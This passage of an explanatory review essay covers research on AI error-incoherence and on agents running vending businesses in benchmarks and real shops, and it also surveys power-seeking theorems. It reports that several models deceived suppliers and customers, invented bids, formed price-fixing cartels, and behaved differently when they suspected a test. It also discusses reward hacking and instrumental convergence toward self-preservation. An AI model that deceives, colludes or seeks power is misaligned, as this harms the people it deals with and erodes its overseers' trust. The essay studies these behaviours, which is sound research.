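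2. Bias² is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0). This is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.
3. Variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to their own average, which is 0.375.
4. The two add up to the total error of 0.5.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Here the value is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

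For their main results, Hägele and colleagues use a version based on logarithms, which can give quite different numbers. The table compares the two versions when the correct answer is A.

| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence (squares) | Error-incoherence (logarithms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, A, A, B | 0.125 | 0.375 | 75% | 100% |
| B, B, B, B | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B, B, B, A | 1.125 | 0.375 | 25% | 33% |
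| A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% | 93% |

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticises the logarithmic version. If a model's most common answer is correct, the bias almost disappears and nearly all the error counts as variance, even if the model is wrong only once in 30 attempts. Over a set of questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. The measure also gives a slightly higher score to a model that leans towards the correct answer than to one that guesses at random.

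This criticism applies most directly when a model gives a single letter as its answer. For the main multiple-choice results on commercial models, Hägele and colleagues instead asked for a probability for each option. They also found the same trends whether the formula used squares or logarithms, so the choice of formula probably affects the size of the numbers more than the direction of the trends.

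For programming tasks, they use squares and score each automatic test of the model's code as a pass or a fail. If a model passes a test with probability p, then:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore the pass rate. Over several tests, it is the chance that a second run would pass a test that the first run failed. Two tests with pass rates of 100% and 0% give an error-incoherence of 0%, while two tests with pass rates of 50% each give 50%, although both pairs have the same average score.

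### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They added the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to study model size.

| Task | What the model does | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 30 per question |
| MMLU | Answers questions on 57 subjects | 30 per question |
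| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes problems in real software | 30 for each of 500 problems |
| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about, for example, being shut down | 30 per question |
| Imitating an optimiser | Takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | 4,096 starting points |

Their most consistent finding was that, on every task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median length of reasoning, and did the same for the number of actions on SWE-bench. The two halves had similar scores, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

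Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. The researchers sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance in every group. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell with size, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly, so error-incoherence rose. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

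Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.06 and 0.09. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, but total error falls by 70% and variance by more than half.

Users of commercial reasoning models can set a budget for reasoning. The researchers tried low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models and budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence differed much more between naturally long and short attempts than between budgets.

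Averaging several answers had a more predictable effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a single answer has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 75% to 23%. This works when a model can answer a question again, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment often cannot return to its starting point and try again.

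### Small models that imitate an optimiser

In the last experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that optimises. The program starts at a random point and moves downhill on a bowl-shaped function of four variables, in steps of a fixed length. The bowl curves 50 times more steeply in one direction than in another, which makes the descent harder. The models learned to predict the next step from the current position, using examples from 20,000 such descents. The researchers then let each model take 2,048 steps by itself from each starting point.

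Larger models followed the program for longer and ended closer to the minimum. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

"Variance" has a different meaning in this experiment. It comes only from differences between starting points, because the models always took the step they rated most likely. An observer who reran a model from the same starting point would see exactly the same path.

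The program they imitate also cannot settle at the minimum. Its steps never get shorter, so it keeps overshooting and coming back. Even a perfect copy would therefore finish at slightly different places around the minimum, and if these were spread evenly, nearly all of its small error would count as variance. Part of the rise in error-incoherence may come from the larger models copying the program well.

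The critical post makes a different objection, that a small model which misses the minimum by a consistent amount lacks ability rather than having the wrong target. David Johnston, who defends the paper in the comments, replies that the result is still some evidence about whether a model first learns the target or how to reach it. That seems fair for this task, where the training examples all point to one correct target, but the result is little evidence about training that rewards a slightly wrong target.

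### Does longer reasoning cause random errors?

Some of the link between length and error-incoherence is unsurprising, because if harder tasks lead to more random errors but the same number of consistent ones, the random share rises. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for question difficulty, but another explanation remains.

A question may have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and three that a long argument can support. Attempts that happen to be long will then end in a wider range of answers, whichever model makes them. In that case, the wider range comes from the question, not from a tendency of models to become erratic.

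In the experiment with reasoning budgets, the researchers deliberately changed how much the models reasoned. Larger budgets mostly reduced error-incoherence slightly, whereas they should have increased it if extra reasoning made errors more random. It seems more likely that models reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly. The evidence is not decisive, because developers do not publish how the budgets work, and a larger budget may also give a model more chances to check its answer.

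Some of the variance on multiple-choice questions also comes from the prompt. For GPQA and MMLU, each group of 30 attempts used ten different sets of example questions, three times each. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but changed its answer when the examples changed, would still show variance, even though a user who always sent the same prompt would see a consistent error.

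Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. But consistent errors build up too, and faster. Suppose each step adds a constant drift of 0.1 and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1:

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

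If errors simply accumulate, the random share of the error therefore falls with length. That share can rise only if the system corrects its consistent errors better than its random ones, or if small deviations make later deviations more likely.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives some evidence for the second possibility. It compares repeated runs of agents from 11 families of leading models with the patterns of tool use that successful runs share. Agents that could do a task sometimes drifted gradually away from these patterns and failed, without any single early mistake that explained the failure. This conclusion assumes that runs of the same model on the same task differ only by chance.

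The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes more specific causes. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it could easily have found, or understand the situation and act on the wrong values. The post predicts that the first cause dominates in long tasks. To tell the causes apart, it suggests repeating the important information just before the decision to see whether the agent corrects itself and, if it does not, explicitly offering it a chance to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both changes would be evidence that the agent acted on the wrong values.

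The post treats all three as kinds of incoherence, but any of them could be random or consistent. An agent that never checks whether a folder is in use before deleting it makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence would be zero. Error-incoherence measures whether a failure repeats, but researchers need experiments like the ones in the post to find out why it happened.

### How much error, and of what kind?

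The main criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* is that error-incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%, but hardly ever fails. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, has an error-incoherence of 0.

Johnston answers that the paper is about very capable systems, so a rock's score does not matter. This answers the objection about the rock but not the one about the nearly perfect system, which is the kind of system the paper is meant to forecast. To judge whether such a system is dangerous, an observer needs to know how much error there is and what its consequences are, as well as what share of it is random.

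Another commenter notes that random behaviour is sometimes the best choice. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability cannot be exploited, but an observer comparing single moves across games would see a lot of variance. Users also want a language model to write a different story each time. The objection does not affect the results on GPQA or SWE-bench, where the target is fixed, but it would be a problem for anyone applying the measure to negotiation, security or creative work.

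One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing with some of the criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They distinguished it from two properties they had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one long attempt are related. They also accepted that some of the writing, especially in the accompanying blog post, overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

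Hägele and colleagues mostly changed terms when they revised *The Hot Mess of AI*. In an earlier abstract, they concluded that larger scale alone seemed unlikely to eliminate "incoherence", which they changed to "error-incoherence" in the revised one. They still forecast in the revised abstract that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In the revised blog post, they call the results "a piece of evidence" for this forecast and describe the finding about length as their most robust.

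On model size, the critical post argues that the original abstract emphasised the exceptions. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as model size increased for four of the five groups of questions, and rose only slightly for the hardest group. The post attributes the rises for Qwen3 to noise. Johnston points out that the commercial models show no clear trend, since Sonnet 4 is more consistent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others. The blog post's description, "an inconsistent relationship", fits these results better than a claim that smarter models are more incoherent.

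### Failures of newer models

Studies from 2026 provide a partial check on newer systems, though none repeats the experiment on reasoning length. They find many consistent failures.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each, with about 61 steps per run. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28. It succeeded in 68% of runs overall, which leaves roughly 384 failures, and 224 of these came from the 28 tasks it always failed. Its error-incoherence would be highest if it was equally likely to succeed on each of the other 45 tasks, but would still be only about 23%. This means that if the agent failed a task and tried it again, it would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

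However, an agent could break a program in eight different ways and still get eight identical scores of "fail". Pass/fail scoring can make failures look more systematic than they are, and the SWE-bench results in *The Hot Mess of AI* also have this weakness.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the wrong answers themselves. Models had to follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order, and each model attempted each of 300 images three times. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% of cases for Kimi-K3, 47% for GPT-5.4, 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and 74% for GLM-4.6V. There are so many possible sequences that two wrong answers would rarely match by chance, so the models must have been misreading the images in a consistent way.

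A smaller example comes from *Memphis* (2026), in which an agent called Sol carried out a simulated project that involved finding lights and stands. A number called a seed fixed the random details of each version of the simulation. In all three rounds of testing, Sol stopped looking for lights when given one seed and improvised stands when given another. In an earlier simulator with different code, 14 of Sol's 16 audited attempts failed because it improvised stands. An observer who had seen a few of these attempts could have predicted the next failure.

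Whether a model contradicts itself within one attempt is a related question, but it needs a different measurement. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that had to keep waiting instead of eating. Among agents that failed, it looked for explanations that contained statements in favour of both waiting and eating. These made up 0.43% of explanations in the quarter with the fewest reasoning words, such as "because" and "although", and 1.54% in the next quarter. The paper interprets this as a link between more reasoning and more inconsistency. But an agent that carefully weighs two options will use more of these words and mention the advantages of both, so some of the supposed contradictions may be ordinary deliberation.

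Whether failures repeat seems to depend heavily on the task. A model that misreads an image is likely to misread it again, while an agent that could complete a long task in several ways may follow a good approach on one run and stray from it on the next. Multiple-choice results from 2025 are therefore a weak guide to how a current agent will fail at a particular job.

### Are optimisers too rare to arise?

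Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule repeatedly takes it from its current state to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* states that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, someone who picked a dynamical system at random would have no chance of getting an optimiser, just as a dart thrown at a square has no chance of landing exactly on a given line.

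In a reply included in the critical post, Claude Opus 4.5 argues that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers use training to move a system towards the behaviour they want rather than picking systems at random, so the rarity of that behaviour among all possible systems is almost no evidence of whether training will produce it.

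The argument also concerns exact optimisers, but a real system doesn't need to be one. A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5, but it has a 2% chance of being within 0.01. The imitation experiment shows how training can bring a model closer to being an optimiser, since larger models copied the optimiser more accurately.

The paper also makes a weaker and more plausible claim, that AI systems will not act as optimisers "without considerable effort". The critical post replies that AI companies are already making that effort, because they want systems that can finish long and difficult tasks, and a system that wanders off task does badly at these. The revised blog post allows for this by describing language models as "natively" dynamical systems that developers have to train to optimise. How close training brings them to optimising is then an empirical question,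 which the counting argument does not help to settle.

### What random errors reveal about goals

Hägele and colleagues hoped to learn whether advanced systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no goal. Johnston gives the best argument that the randomness of a system's errors bears on this question. Suppose a system is very good at achieving its goal, but the goal is wrong. It should consistently choose the action that best serves that goal, unless another action is just as good, so its failures should look consistent to its users. A system that picked a new goal at random every day would keep undoing its own work, so it could hardly be as effective. High variance and low bias in a system's errors are therefore evidence against its being a capable system with the wrong goal, though Johnston does not claim to know how strong this evidence is.

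The argument works only if the wrong goal would affect the answers to the tasks being tested. The critical post objects that the paper practically assumes away systems that hide their aims. Such a system would have every reason to answer science questions as well as it could, so its remaining mistakes would be unintentional. Those mistakes could be random whether or not the system had a wrong goal, so their randomness would not be evidence against one.

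The model-written evaluations are more relevant to goals, because they ask models about things like being disconnected. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length here too. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest, but it shows that a single answer can be poor evidence of a settled wish to survive. An answer is also only a statement about what the model would do, and models' stated values often differ from their choices.

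The paper divides bias into two parts. One is the average difference between what a model does and what its training rewarded. The other is the difference between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear correct answers. Where it is not negligible, they expect it to become the main source of error as models improve, because better models have less variance and follow their training more closely. They therefore recommend more work on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend.

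For example, suppose developers rewarded the purchasing program for low sticker prices instead of low totals. An early version might buy the $104 offer on half of its runs and other offers on the rest, so its choices would look random. A better version would buy the $104 offer every time, exactly as it was trained to, and its error-incoherence would fall to zero.

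## How do models pursue a goal over long tasks?

An agent that runs a business has to work with the stock and cash left by its earlier decisions, so one misreading can spoil months of later choices. In contrast, a purchasing program that buys the wrong part loses a few dollars, and the mistake doesn't affect its next purchase. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on long tasks since early 2025 by having them run vending machines, first in a simulation and then in real offices.

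### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, and send a helper program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, product range, season and weather. The model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its own history, but it could keep notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the model failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at cost price.

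| Player | Runs | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| One person | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 |

Four of the nine models ended with less, on average, than the $500 they started with. Sonnet had the highest average but made a profit in only three of its five runs. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the three profitable runs must have averaged at least $3,360. o3-mini earned much less on average but made a profit in four of its five runs.

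In its best run, Sonnet kept track of remaining stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, and its problems began with a delivery. Suppliers' emails gave an expected delivery date, and models often tried to stock the machine that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. If the goods weren't there yet, the helper program reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

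Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist. It misread the bankruptcy rule to mean that ten days without sales made the business bankrupt, and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When reminded to continue, it insisted that the business no longer existed, although $476 remained.

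The same misunderstanding about deliveries led several models to fail, but they reacted in very different ways. o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the problem and later typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and ended up threatening the supplier with legal action at one second's notice. An observer could have learned to predict the first mistake but not the reaction to it. A measure like error-incoherence would miss this difference if it were calculated only from final balances.

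Backlund and Petersson doubt that forgetting fully explains the failures. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its history had filled the 30,000-token memory, and across models the two dates were only weakly correlated (0.17). GPT-4o mini also did worse with a longer memory than with a shorter one. These results are good evidence that the length of the input did not itself cause the failures. They are weaker evidence against forgetting, because a model keeps losing old messages after its memory fills up and may not need a lost fact until weeks later.

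### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company worked with Andon Labs to have its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model's instructions were to generate profits. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could message it with requests.

The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking costs. It offered a 25% discount to employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. It also claimed for a time to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

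Anthropic suspects that the model gave in to customers because its training had taught it to be helpful. If so, the discounts came partly from a second objective that competed with profit. But this does not explain all of the losses. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have served both objectives, since it would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85.

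The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a more successful shop, run by Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic showed the model what each item had cost and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but the company counts the required checks among the most useful changes.

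Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, to put pressure on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared the weakness it was supposed to correct. Customers could still exploit both agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

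### Higher scores, still far below the estimated maximum

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model again starts with $500, but it runs the business for a simulated year and its score is the final bank balance. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* results page.

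The table combines scores from the leaderboard and two other sources. The Opus 4.6 score comes from the article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and the GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
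| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |

These averages come from five or six runs each, so small differences could easily be chance. The leaderboard gives Opus 5 a margin of plus or minus $2,094, far more than its $245 lead over Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by more than $4,300, which is harder to attribute to chance. Newer models do not always earn more, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

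Reaching $63,000 requires an average profit of about $171 a day, and GPT-6 Astra made about $41. The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strategy could earn, and it may be too high, since the only person in the 2025 experiment earned less than Sonnet's average. Even if the true maximum were half the estimate, the best model would still earn only about half of it.

### Cartels and invented bids

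The models differed in conduct as well as profit. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, and deceived suppliers about its purchase history. In Andon Labs' "Arena" version, several models operate machines at the same location and can trade with and email each other. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

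Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors. The model still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found no other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, so its better conduct might seem to have reduced its earnings.

Most of the mistakes Andon Labs describes had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of its Coke well above competitors' prices even after sales had stopped. Honesty may have contributed to its weakness in negotiation, because a model that invents rival offers has an advantage. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted.

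Opus 4.8 also did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", although it still earned less than Opus 4.7. At "Max", it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often to stay within its memory limit. Andon Labs suspects that it lost more information as a result. If so, the extra reasoning removed information the model needed later, an effect it did not take into account.

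The results for Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, are another reason to doubt that misconduct explains high scores. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, yet earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In the Arena, it was the only model to propose price-fixing, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did.

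In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

Opus 5 earned more than Fable 5's predecessors, but it also used deception. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it invented supplier bids while earning an average of $11,182. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarises a report that Opus 5 also colluded with rival agents in the Arena. It finished second there with about $7,000, between GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and Kimi K3 (about $3,200). TechFeed adds that Anthropic had just said Opus 5 had the lowest rate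 of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model that rarely deceives people across a wide range of tests may still do so often when its instructions reward only money.

In September 2026, Andon Labs found no collusion by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four Arena games.

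### Following orders, playing a game, or maximising?

"Do whatever it takes" comes close to inviting ruthless behaviour, so some of this conduct may be obedience. But the instruction cannot explain why GPT-5.5 refused every cartel while Fable 5 proposed them. The models must also differ in what they tend to do when an instruction sets no clear limits. An experimenter could measure the effect of the wording by asking the same model to run a profitable business within the law and counting how often it still lies or tries to form cartels.

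Some models also suspected that nobody real was involved. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it expected the simulation to penalise collusion. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model behave worse, because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or better, because it thinks somebody may be checking. Either way, the results are uncertain evidence of how the model would act in a real business.

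Tests in which models run real businesses have so far shown more about how competent the models are than about how ruthless they are. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent, which Andon Labs gave $100,000 and two human employees. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) was passing on a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise and run their own online businesses. One of these businesses, which sells same-day funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503. Many new businesses run by people also lose money, so these results do not show that the models are worse than human founders.

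The simulated results show that a model can use ruthless tactics without optimising well. Suppose a model joins a cartel and raises its prices by 34%, as Opus 4.8 did with its main drinks in one run, but sells half as much as an honest competitor because its machine is half empty. Its revenue is then 67% of what the competitor would earn with a full machine at the old prices. Observers might think the model was a relentless maximiser if they saw only the cartel emails, or that it had no interest in profit if they saw only the half-empty machine.

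Treating the models as profit maximisers helps predict the direction of many choices, such as pushing suppliers for lower prices. But it badly overestimates their final balances, by a factor of about four for GPT-6 Astra if Andon Labs' estimate is right. The balances alone also do not show whether a model lacked the ability to earn more or had it and did not use it. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending businesses, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and cites tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

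### When more is not better

In a vending business, a higher balance is always better, so the task can't test whether a model stops when it has enough. In the BioBlue experiments, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) told models to keep quantities within bounds, which made overshooting as much a failure as falling short. The models sometimes drifted into pushing one quantity up without limit. If a store should hold between 40 and 60 units, for example, an agent that adds ten units at every step does well until the store passes 60, and every step after that takes it further out of range.

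To an observer, the model seems to drift towards maximising one quantity, though nobody had asked it to. It may treat more as better regardless of its instructions. It may instead have lost track of the upper limit and kept repeating an action that had worked before, much as o3-mini kept typing commands that did nothing. Restating the limit just before each decision would help to distinguish these explanations.

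## Is a system that does not maximise safer, and would it stay that way?

A shopkeeper who wants between 40 and 60 units in stock doesn't need a system that maximises any quantity. If the worst dangers of advanced AI come from maximising, developers might avoid them by building systems that have limited aims or that don't always choose the best option.

The most discussed danger is power-seeking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these would be useful to all of them. This idea, called instrumental convergence, usually assumes that agents choose whatever best serves their goals.

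### Counting the outcomes behind a choice

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the tendency to seek power does not depend on maximising. In their example, a ghost kills Pac-Man at once if he turns left. If he turns right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple.

Suppose a decision rule's settings are the values of three outcomes, which are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, 5 in two and 0 in two. The table shows how likely Pac-Man is to survive under different rules.

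| Decision rule | Death is worth 0 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 10 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick the best outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational, with a precision of 1 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 67% |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Pick the worst outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The averages match because each rule depends only on the numbers, regardless of which outcomes they belong to. Each outcome therefore gets the same total probability over the six orders, and two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to survive.

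Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that for such a rule, if one set contains n copies of another, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For example, if turning right led to 500 times as many outcomes as turning left, the ratio would be at least 500 to 1. They count keeping more outcomes within reach as a form of power. A rule that turns left whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

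A system also needs some ability before anyone can retarget it. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it to other rooms. Better algorithms explore more of the game and respond to more kinds of reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and eventually to produce agents that seek power over people.

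The theorem alone is not enough to support that forecast. Like the argument that optimisers are too rare to arise, it counts possibilities without showing which ones training produces. If developers reject every version of a program that resists being switched off, it hardly matters that such versions outnumber the others 500 to 1 among all possible settings. The count matters where training does not determine the settings, for instance in situations the developers never tested.

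The result also depends on what the settings assign values to. Suppose a player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions and dies unless he climbs down a ladder. If the rule for choosing actions assigns values to final outcomes, most settings make the player climb down, because more outcomes lie beyond the ladder. If the rule assigns values to the actions themselves and picks the highest, only one setting in five makes him climb down. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind of rule less worrying but less useful. To apply the theorem to a trained system, an observer would have to know which kind of rule describes the system better.

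Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. Two other philosophers have asked what follows if we accept that an AI system's goals might as well be random.

### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful for Sia to have from what it would be rational for her to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay her.

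*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Anyone predicting a catastrophe must therefore show both that power would help an AI system and that the system would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain that power.

Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. With three or more options, however, some become more likely than others, and Gallow finds three biases:

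1. Sia tends to prefer plans that leave less to chance.
2. In many decisions, she tends to keep her current desires.
3. She tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices later.

The bias towards keeping desires arises because keeping them leaves more outcomes open. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose A. She may care about the change itself as well as the prize, so getting A with changed desires is a different outcome from getting A with her original ones. That makes three outcomes, two of which require her to keep her desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping them.

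The bias towards later choices works in the same way. If Sia can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, she has only a 20% chance of liking the first one best, so she lets it pass 80% of the time. But keeping more choices open can be dangerous. Suppose she can stop or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice after each round she survives, for up to five rounds. Her six plans are to stop after zero, one, two, three, four or five rounds. If all six are equally likely, she plays the first round five times out of six, although it has a one-in-six chance of killing her.

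The biases can also conflict, because plans that begin by gaining power may leave Sia with more choices but are often less predictable. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger in one such case. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe by default.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same results as if it had been destroyed.

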